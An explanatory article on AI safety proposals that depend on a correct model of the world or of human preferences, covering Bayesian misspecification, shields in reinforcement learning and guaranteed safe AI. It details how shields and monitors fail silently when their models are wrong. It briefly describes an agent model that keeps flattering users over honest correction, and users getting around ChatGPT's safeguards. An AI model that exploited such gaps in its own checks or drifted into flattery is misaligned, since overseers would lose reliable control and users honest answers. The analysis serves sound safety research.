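# Alignment proposals that assume a correct model of the world or of human preferences

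## What it means for a safety method to rest on a wrong model

Many proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe assume that some model is correct. The model may describe a robot's surroundings, or how a person's choices reveal what that person wants. A mathematical proof can show that the system will behave acceptably if the model is correct, but it cannot show that the model fits the world.

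Engineers who generate controllers automatically from a specification write the condition as Ass → Gua, meaning that if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the weakness of this formula with a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When a 101st arrives, the assumption is false and the implication is true whatever the system does, so a controller that stopped serving all the planes would still meet its specification. A controller can also meet its specification by driving its environment to break the assumptions, much as a coach who promises a win as long as no player gets hurt can keep the promise by injuring a player.

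### Models of the world and models of people

A world model is a description, explicit or learned, of how the environment changes in response to actions. A human model is an assumed relation between what a person wants or believes and what that person chooses, says or approves. Suppose a household robot watches its owner stack magazines on a table. Its world model covers what will happen if it lifts the stack, and its human model covers what the stacking reveals about the owner's wishes. A bad world model can cause the robot to drop the magazines, while a bad human model may lead it to flawlessly carry out a plan that nobody wanted, such as throwing them away.

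A model of the world or of human preferences can belong to the designer, the overseer or the AI. The designer, who builds the system and fixes its models and specifications in advance, may write a model into the code or leave it implicit in the training setup. The overseer, the person or process that judges, corrects or stops the system, relies on a model of what the system did and what will follow from it. The AI may learn a model from data. A mistake in the designer's model remains until someone revises the system, whereas a learned model may improve with experience.

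The usual formal setting for a world model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption fails for a robot whose battery wears out with use if the state leaves out the battery's condition.

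### Uncertain among hypotheses, or wrong about all of them

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities, or does not know what a person wants, can spread its uncertainty over several hypotheses. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and rescales so that the results sum to one. The outcome is the posterior:

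$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(e\mid h')}$$

A learning problem is realizable if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers and has nonzero prior probability. Under fairly mild conditions, enough data will then lead the learner to the true hypothesis. A model is misspecified if the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that in ordinary models with finitely many parameters, a poor prior loses its influence as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix misspecification. Jewson adds that models are almost never exactly specified in practice.

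AI researchers also use "misspecification" more loosely. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any mistake the designer makes in turning an intended task into an actual one, such as leaving a detail out of a reward function. The two senses can overlap, as when a designer trains a conversational system on simulated people with quirks that real people lack, but whether learning will repair an error depends on whether the model is misspecified in the statistical sense.

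For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.8, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 1.3125. So as heads and tails accumulate in equal numbers, which suggests a fair coin, the learner becomes more confident that the probability of heads is 0.3.

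The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast. For a true distribution $P$ and a hypothesis $Q$ it is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. From the fair coin to the hypothesis 0.3, it is ½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.087 nats. To the hypothesis 0.8, it is about 0.223 nats. Each toss adds the difference, 0.136 nats on average, to the log-odds for 0.3 over 0.8. After 100 tosses, the expected log-odds are about 13.6 nats, or odds of roughly 800,000 to 1.

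Luck still matters after 100 tosses. A fair coin gives 57 or more heads about one time in ten, and the learner then favours 0.8. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it favours 0.8 is below one in ten thousand, and it will almost certainly have put nearly all its probability on 0.3. If its list had included the true value, 0.5, the first 100 tosses would have favoured 0.5 over 0.3 by an expected 8.7 nats, or odds of about 6,000 to 1.

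Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside the "asymptotic carrier", the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth among those the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters. Without such conditions, the posterior can fail to gather around even the best available hypothesis, as in the cases Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) study in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

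The carrier may also contain several points, and then the posterior need not converge at all. If the learner's list is instead 0.3 and 0.7, which are equally far from a fair coin, the log-odds take a random walk, moving 0.85 nats up or down with each toss. After 100 tosses they are typically about 8.5 nats from zero, so the learner favours one of two equally wrong hypotheses at odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. Given enough further tosses, it will favour the other just as strongly.

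A high posterior probability therefore shows how strongly a hypothesis is favored over the others on the list, not how close it is to the truth. The coin data do show that the leading hypothesis fits poorly, since a bias of 0.3 implies about 30 heads in 100, and 50 is more than four standard deviations away. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so someone has to check that fit separately.

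Even when none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner never predicts much worse than the best one on its list, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. Its total loss, in nats, exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most the negative log of the hypothesis's prior probability, which for the coin learner is 0.69. But the best hypothesis may still be poor, and safety usually depends on more than prediction. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities or causal structure may be wrong.

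They also doubt that an AI system acting in the real world could count on realizability, since the system is part of the world and smaller than it, and so cannot represent every way the world might be. Realizability is harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is not itself computable in the required sense, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not among those the first considers, and theorems that assume it is do not apply.

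A system that acts on its model shapes the data it learns from, unlike a learner that only observes a coin. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that can either agree with a user or honestly correct them, and that receives approval or disapproval in return. The agent's model has a single parameter θ, the probability that agreement wins approval. In the model, honesty wins approval with probability 1 − θ, so the model cannot represent a user who likes both.

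Suppose real users approve of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. An agent with a correct model would be honest. An agent that starts out always agreeing sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, concludes from the formula that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. Its prediction about agreement is correct. It is wrong only about honesty, which it never tries, so comparing its predictions with outcomes, the check that caught the coin learner, won't reveal the mistake. An agent can get stuck this way just because its model lacks a distinction, though the one-parameter model is a simplification and real language models need not confuse agreement with honesty so completely.

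### A wrong number and a wrong structure

The coin learner correctly assumed independent tosses with a fixed bias, but it considered only wrong values for that bias. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 would fix this. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a learner that considers every possible bias will settle on 0.5 and predict the next toss no better than chance, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable. It fails because no bias can express the dependence of each toss on the last.

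*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "structural model error" for cases where a model's equations differ from those of the system and no choice of parameter values will remove the difference. Under parameter uncertainty, the equations are right but some of the parameter values are unknown. This distinction is not the same as the one between realizability and misspecification, because a wrong parameter value can also exclude the truth. *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy* (2023), a paper on ion channel models, includes an example where the equations are correct but one parameter is fixed at an incorrect value, so the true parameters lie outside the space that the fitting can search.

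For wrong numbers in an MDP there is an exact account of the damage. The simulation lemma compares two MDPs with the same states and actions but slightly different transition probabilities and rewards. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most $\epsilon_R$, and let the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon_T$ in any state. Lobel and Parr prove that the value of any policy then differs between the two by at most

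$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

and that no smaller bound is possible. A system that plans its best policy in the wrong MDP loses at most twice this amount in the right one.

The bound shrinks smoothly to zero as the errors do, but it can grow quickly with them. Suppose the rewards are correct and $\epsilon_T$ = 0.01, so that the model assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. The value can then be off by about 4% of its maximum with a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps, and by 33% with a factor of 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred.

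Structural errors come with no comparable assurance. Frigg and colleagues imagine a forecaster who models the fish population of a pond with the equation $r_{t+1}=4r_t(1-r_t)$, where $r$ is the population as a share of the maximum and each step is a week. The true equation contains a small extra term that changes the following week's value by at most 0.005. The researchers ran 1,024 starting points through both equations. The two resulting probability distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the forecaster was giving high probability to events that did not happen and low probability to those that did.

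This does not contradict the simulation lemma, because the two results use different measures of closeness. The lemma compares the probabilities that two models assign to each state. If one deterministic equation sends the population to 0.500 and another sends it to 0.495, they put all their probability on different states, so they are as far apart as possible by the lemma's measure. A designer who calls a model "nearly right" therefore has to specify which measure of closeness they are using.

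Researchers disagree about how often small structural errors do this much harm. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that such errors sometimes do and ask how common these cases are. Frigg and Smith, in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), reply that the criticisms fail and restate their claim for models whose dynamics are structurally unstable. The pond example shows that a small error does not always have small effects, but it does not establish that a typical model used in AI safety behaves like the pond.

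Structural error is also easy to hide. Climate modellers adjust dozens of parameters until simulations match observations. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parameters end up compensating for faults in the equations, so that simulated temperature may improve while rainfall gets worse. Modellers commonly respond by allowing a larger mismatch with observations, which can conceal the conflict. In work included in *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), Golaz and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the same model be fitted separately to two sets of data to expose such conflicts. If no single value of a parameter suits both sets, the model's structure is at fault.

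In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt illustrates a wrong model with a straight line fitted to part of a curve. The line fits plenty of data well, but a different part of the curve would have produced a different line. He worries more about quantities that nobody observes directly, such as a person's preferences. A model can predict what people choose even when the variable labeled "preference" represents something else.

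### Graceful degradation and collapse

Bloem and colleagues say that, ideally, slightly violating the assumptions behind any conditional guarantee should only slightly violate the guarantee. A safety method degrades gracefully if harm grows in proportion to the model's error, or if the system becomes more cautious as its model gets worse. It collapses if a small or plausible error removes the protection entirely, often with no visible sign. Four questions help predict which will happen, and the coin learner, now betting on its conclusions, can serve as a test case.

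- Does harm grow smoothly with the error? Only in part. A learner convinced of 0.3 will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails and is worth 50. Had its list offered 0.45 in place of 0.3, it would overpay by at most 5 cents. But if the true chance of heads is 0.56 the learner settles in the long run on 0.3, and if it is 0.57 the learner settles on 0.8. A tiny change in the coin reverses the bets.
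- Would the system or its overseer notice? The learner would not, since its posterior looks just as it would if 0.3 were true. An overseer who counted heads would notice quickly.
- Does the system become more cautious? It does the reverse, and grows more certain with every hundred tosses. Statisticians can slow this by giving the likelihood less weight, but the learner still ends at 0.3.
- Is there a fallback that does not share the assumption? A cap on the size of each bet limits the losses whatever the bias of the coin. A second learner that checks the first against the same two hypotheses adds nothing, because it will be wrong on the same tosses and just as sure.

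## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions with a wrong model of the environment

A shield blocks an agent's action when a model of the environment predicts that the action could lead to harm. Engineers mostly use shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Without a shield, an agent learning to drive might have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. Like the cap on the coin learner's bets, a shield works whatever the agent has learned, but unlike the cap, it needs a model of the environment.

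### From a safety rule to a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use little energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". For example, the rule against overflow is G(level < 100). Software then translates the rules into a safety automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks a rule.

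The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what can happen next. In the tank's abstraction, each second 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, or none if it is closed, and up to 1 litre flows out. The abstraction contains no probabilities. It must include every event that does happen, and it may include others.

Software then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game. The environment can produce any event that the abstraction allows, the system chooses the actions, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. Solving the game yields the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the game inside that region. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's unsafe choices with safe ones.

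The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. A simpler check that closed the valve at 99 litres would act too late, since the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rules, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could cause a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both results assume that the designer has already built the abstraction, and the paper's list of assumptions includes the words "We have constructed an abstraction". *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that automates most of the other steps, and describes specifying a model of the environment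 as the remaining requirement.

If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win for the system. They need some rule like this, because a system that had to win in every conceivable environment could rarely win. But every action from the paradise state keeps the game won, so a shield that follows the construction literally will block nothing once its model has proved wrong. Likewise, the flight controller could ignore all its planes after the 101st arrived.

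Suppose the tank's valve actually lets in 3 litres per second, and the agent opens it at 93 litres while nobody is drawing water. The level reaches 96 litres after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three, so the tank overflows. The proof implies that the agent cannot break a rule before some observation contradicts the abstraction, and here the 3-litre rise in the first second contradicts it. The shield makes no use of this warning, even though there are still two seconds in which to close the valve early, which would break the rule about wear but prevent the overflow.

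An error on the cautious side does less damage. If the designer had allowed for an inflow of 4 litres per second, the shield would have kept the valve closed above 87 litres, and the tank would have been safe at 3 litres per second too. Designers therefore tend to err towards caution. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes driving experiments, used a conservative model that matched the simulator most of the time, which was enough to enforce the safety rule there. But the model needed tuning for each application, and the thesis warns that planning for the worst case can limit an agent's usefulness too much. For example, a car that prepares for everything other drivers could do may never pull out of a junction.

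### Limiting a risk that no action can remove

In many tasks, every useful action carries some risk, so a probabilistic shield allows a limited chance of harm. Its model must therefore contain probabilities, which can be wrong even when the model includes every possible event.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each step it takes along a ledge. At each step it slips off with probability $p$. It can stop safely at any time, and the designer accepts a total risk of 10%. The risk of $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the robot slipped once in 100 trials, the best estimate of $p$ is 1%, and a shield that uses this estimate will allow 10 steps, for a risk of 9.6%. If $p$ is really 5%, those 10 steps carry a risk of 40%. With $p$ at 5%, about 4% of sets of 100 trials would contain at most one slip and so produce an estimate this low.

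A small error in the estimate of $p$ does little harm here. If $p$ is 1.2%, the risk is 11.4%, slightly over the limit. But the shield's behaviour gives no sign of the error, since it permits exactly 10 steps in every case. Even if $p$ is 1%, the robot has about a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a slip. The best estimate of $p$ is then zero, and the shield will let the robot walk forever.

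Even a shield with a perfect model can fail if it checks each action separately. The shields that Pranger and Könighofer describe calculate the risk of an action by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and compare that risk with a threshold. On the ledge, the risk of one more step is always 1%, because the robot could stop right after it. Every step therefore passes a 10% threshold, but the total risk over many steps can grow well past 10%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in the common "δ-shields", which compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available.

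Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on total risk and avoid interfering with every agent already within that limit. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the limit is a 50% chance of death. An agent that would take the deadly door only in the left room is within the limit, and so is one that would take it only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with either agent must leave both deadly doors open, so an agent that would take the deadly door in either room will always die. The shield can't prevent this because it observes only what the agent does in the room it enters, not what it would have done in the other.

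### Planning for the worst model in a set

A shield can assume the worst value in a confidence interval instead of using its best estimate. The interval is a range calculated from the trials by a method that captures the true value, for example, 95% of the time. For probabilities, a standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval. After $N$ trials without a slip, its upper end at 95% confidence is $1-0.025^{1/N}$, or about 3.6% for 100 trials. At 3.6% per step, the total risk is 7.1% for two steps and 10.5% for three, so the shield permits two.

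| Evidence and method | Slip probability the shield uses | Steps it permits | Real risk if $p$ = 1% | Real risk if $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 slip in 100, best estimate | 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 0 slips in 100, best estimate | 0% | no limit | up to 100% | up to 100% |
| 1 slip in 100, upper end of interval | 5.4% | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0 slips in 100, upper end of interval | 3.6% | 2 | 2% | 9.8% |
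| 100 slips in 10,000, upper end of interval | 1.2% | 8 | 7.7% | 34% |

The robot hardly moves when it has little data, and it earns more as it gets more data. The coin learner lacked this caution. The last row shows the limits of this caution, since after 10,000 trials a slip probability of 5% is all but impossible only if nothing has changed since the trials. If the ledge has iced over, the robot that learned from 10,000 trials is in much more danger than the one that learned from 100, because it has less margin for error.

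*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from a single probability to a whole environment. It uses a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action instead of the exact values in an ordinary MDP. This uncertainty set turns the problem into a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for safety. The shield has to keep the chance of breaking an LTL safety rule below a limit whatever the adversary picks.

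To do this, the shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still spend. The budget starts at the overall limit. To take action $a$ in state $s$ with budget $y$, the agent must assign a new budget $v(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might come next, so that

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y,$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set. In words, the average new budget must not exceed the current one, even under the worst probabilities. Each $v(s')$ must also cover the risk that would remain in $s'$ if the agent acted as safely as possible from there on.

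On the ledge, a fall uses a budget of 1, or 100%. If the upper bound on the chance of falling is 3.6% per step and the starting budget is 10%, the robot has 6.6% left after a successful first step and 3.1% after a second. A third step would need 3.6%, so the robot must either stop or randomise, taking the step with a probability of 0.86 and otherwise stopping.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent that complies with the shield stays within the limit in every MDP in the uncertainty set, so the guarantee holds in the real environment if the set contains the true probabilities. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the shield permits every policy that is safe across the whole set. This is consistent with the result about the two rooms, because here the agent has to divide its budget before the coin flip. It can assign all the risk to the left room or all of it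 to the right, but not to both.

The guarantee for the real environment holds only with the probability that all the intervals are correct. If each of $\psi$ intervals misses the true value with probability at most $\tau$, all of them are correct with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$. Large environments therefore need wide intervals or a lot of data. If the ledge were one of 1,000 transitions and the designer still wanted 95% confidence overall, 100 trials without a slip would give an upper end of just over 10%, and the shield would not permit a single step.

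The researchers tested four shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid containing bombs and the video game Pacman. In the grid and in one Pacman variant, the agent's chosen move fails 10% of the time. One shield used the true probabilities, and another used best estimates. The other two used probability intervals, one with advance knowledge of which transitions are possible and one without it. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every combination of state and action, then trained an agent with each shield.

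The best-estimate shield often missed the safety requirement with small and moderate numbers of samples, even though its agents often earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In slippery Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could satisfy the requirement. With few samples, agents using the interval shields earned less and were safer than they needed to be. Their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities as the number of samples grew.

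These experiments are good evidence that ignoring sampling error is dangerous. They are weaker evidence that the interval shields reach the strictest target, a 99% chance of keeping the rule, because each measurement covered only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. For that target, the proof matters more than the experiments. The samples also came from the same simulator in which the agents later acted, so the experiments tested the effect of having too little data but not the effect of having data from the wrong environment.

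### What a wider interval does not cover

No number of trials can show that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which states can follow which (the transition graph) or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If the designer's graph leaves out a possible transition, such as a slip, that transition has no probability interval that could be widened to account for it.

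A wrong minimum probability can be just as harmful. Suppose the designer assumes that any transition that can happen does so at least 1% of the time. After 368 trials without a slip, the interval method rules out slipping, and the shield permits any number of steps. If the robot actually slips 0.5% of the time, it has about a 16% chance of getting through those trials without slipping, and the shield will let it walk until it falls. If the designer had listed the slip as possible, the same trials would have given an upper bound of 1% on its probability and a limit of 10 steps.

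The shield's states must also include everything that affects safety. Suppose the ledge is wet on a fifth of all days, and the robot slips 5% of the time when it is wet and never when it is dry. If the model has no variable for the weather, 10,000 trials spread over many days will give an estimated slip rate of about 1%, and the shield will permit 8 steps on any day. The risk averages about 7% over the year, which is within the limit, but it is 34% on a wet day. A robot used only in the rainy season faces that higher risk every day.

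Shielding also requires correctly identifying the system's current state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies intervals to an agent's perception errors. Its guarantee requires the true pattern of errors to lie within the set the shield allows for, which is only probable. The guaranteed level of safety can also fall quickly as the number of steps grows.

### Shields that update their models

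An interval also describes only the period its data came from. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) deals with change by letting the shield keep learning. The shield counts how often each state follows each action and multiplies old counts by a factor below 1 so that recent events matter more. It periodically recalculates its policy, but the list of possible transitions stays fixed.

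Adaptive shields were tested on a simulated road crossing where traffic lights changed every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, one road began to carry 65% of the arriving cars, and queues built up. The shields could override the lights, and they updated every 500 seconds from the 1,000th second on. They reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. However, these shields minimise an average cost and do not guarantee safety. Mistakes are also less serious in traffic, where the shield can learn from queues that only delay drivers, than on the ledge, where it would learn from falls.

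The factor that discounts old counts also requires a compromise between precise estimates and fast adaptation. A factor of 0.9 gives the shield a memory of about 10 observations, too few to distinguish a slip probability of 1% from one of 5%. A factor of 0.999 gives it a memory of about 1,000, so it needs hundreds of steps to detect that the ledge has iced over.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that keeps a formal guarantee while it learns. The paper proves that a controller is safe for every value of an unknown quantity between certain bounds, and the shield tightens those bounds as measurements arrive. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track, but its actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by an unknown linear formula. If the train is known to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared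 or more, it needs up to 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements show that it brakes at 0.8 or more, it needs at most 250 metres and may brake later.

This guarantee depends on the formula being linear and constant, and on measurement errors following a normal distribution of known width. In this example the bounds can only tighten, so if rain later cuts the braking rate to 0.6, the train will need 333 metres while the shield still allows for 250. Feng and colleagues also treat a track whose slope varies with position. There the bound loosens as the train moves away from where the slope was measured, at a rate that depends on how sharply the designer assumes the slope can change.

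Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, study robots for which friction or gravity varies between runs. Their shield infers the current dynamics from recent movements and uses its past prediction errors to set a safety margin. In simulations it led to fewer safety violations than other methods, including under conditions that the training had not covered. They also prove a bound on the average rate of violations that depends on the size of the prediction errors, so in their setting a somewhat worse model gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

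Using the model's own uncertainty to set the margin still requires assuming that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. Its safety theorem assumes, among other things, that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the real errors stay within a fixed multiple of the error bars. This assumption fails if the model is wrong and overconfident.

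A shield can also start with no model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds an approximate model from the agent's experience during training. The shield blocks actions that resemble ones that led to harm before, and permits actions the agent has never tried, because otherwise the agent could not explore. In experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of harmful events, but the agent still had to experience some before the shield could block similar actions.

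### Noticing that the model is wrong

Another approach is to check the model while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses an algorithm called ModelPlex, which derives two checks from a model and its safety proof. The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor compares the states before and after an action, and raises an alarm if the change is impossible under the model. In the water tank, it would have raised the alarm after one second.

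Fulton and Platzer start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and permit only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the system discards it, which usually allows the agent more actions. The agent can also choose actions to rule models out.

This guarantees safety only if one of the candidates is accurate, which is the realizability condition again. If observations contradict every candidate, no models remain, so every action is trivially safe under all remaining models. As with the paradise state, the designer has to add a separate fallback, such as stopping the vehicle.

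A model monitor works best when the model rules some events out. A single slip is possible whether $p$ is 1% or 5%, so it doesn't rule out either value. If $p$ is 5%, each step adds an average of about 0.041 nats of evidence against 1%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 73 steps, during which the robot would fall three or four times.

Detecting a false assumption also does not determine what the system should do next. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine with a pump. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

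Their system compares each observation with a written list of assumptions. When an observation violates an assumption, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. If no controller can then satisfy all the rules, it weakens the rules too, and builds a new shield. In the mine, the revised rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

In the mine experiment, an agent behind a fixed shield that enforced both rules complied in every training run but in none of the test runs, where high water and methane could occur together. An agent behind the repairing shield complied in all of them. The result was the same in Seaquest, a submarine video game, when oxygen began to run out faster than the designers had assumed. Two methods that train an agent to avoid violations without a shield also kept the submarine safe, but their agents earned about a third of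 the reward earned with the repairing shield. In the mine, agents trained with those methods complied only 1% of the time.

The researchers measured compliance against the repaired rules, which are weaker than the originals. In the mine, the repaired system also relies on a new assumption that the methane will eventually clear for long enough to pump the water out. If it never clears, the mine floods. The soundness theorem for the repair does not determine which rule should be relaxed. A repair that let the pump run in methane whenever the water was high would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, so someone has to decide whether a flood or an explosion is worse.

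Pausing the agent during a repair is safe only if the mine doesn't need the agent to act in the meantime. In both experiments, the designers had written down the assumption that failed, and the system could observe the failure. They did not list the assumption that the methane sensor works, so if the sensor fails and reports clean air, the system will find nothing to repair and the pump will keep running.

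## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that hold relative to a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would extend proofs like those behind shields to AI systems far more capable than a valve controller. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it a shared definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. A car that drives a million miles without human help probably fails rarely under the test conditions, but those conditions may change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

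### Three components and one condition

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. In the hot-water tank's shield, the abstraction was the world model, the rules about the level and the valve were the specification, and the software that solved the game was the verifier.

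The AI system can be a black box. Suppose a large neural network proposes a schedule for a power grid. The verifier checks whether the schedule would overload a power line according to the world model, and nobody needs to understand how the network produced the schedule. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the relation between the network's inputs and outputs, for example that the schedule never lists a negative amount of power.

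The definition adds that the world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects conservatively. Like the tank's abstraction, such a model allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be accurate without being exact, and accuracy is enough for a safety proof.

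The verifier cannot confirm that this condition holds. If the grid model leaves out the way power lines sag in hot weather, the verifier will still accept the proof.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The last column below gives one place where an error could remain at each level, and is not part of their ranking.

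| Level | World model | Where an error could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's implementation | In assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Inside a network that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | In questions that no human-made model covers |
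| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | In mistakes that the experts share |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | In facts that physics does not supply |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | In the match between the proof and the physical machine |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses an explicit world model. Level 0 leaves its assumptions about the world implicit, while Level 5 requires a guarantee that holds in every possible world. A proof that a sorting program puts any list in order is close to Level 5. Few rules about harm can take this form, because whether an action harms someone usually depends on what the world is like.

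Level 4 relies on current physics being extremely accurate within certain domains, so the specification must also keep the system inside those domains. But even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to infer from data.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know or control. Writing one by hand for an economy or an ecosystem may be impossible, in which case a machine would have to learn the model, for example as a posterior over many theories. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. A conclusion that depends on both is only as well supported as the weaker model.

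### Modelling people as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which includes a set of possible behaviours for each person without having to assign probabilities to them. The verifier must show that the specification holds for all of these behaviours.

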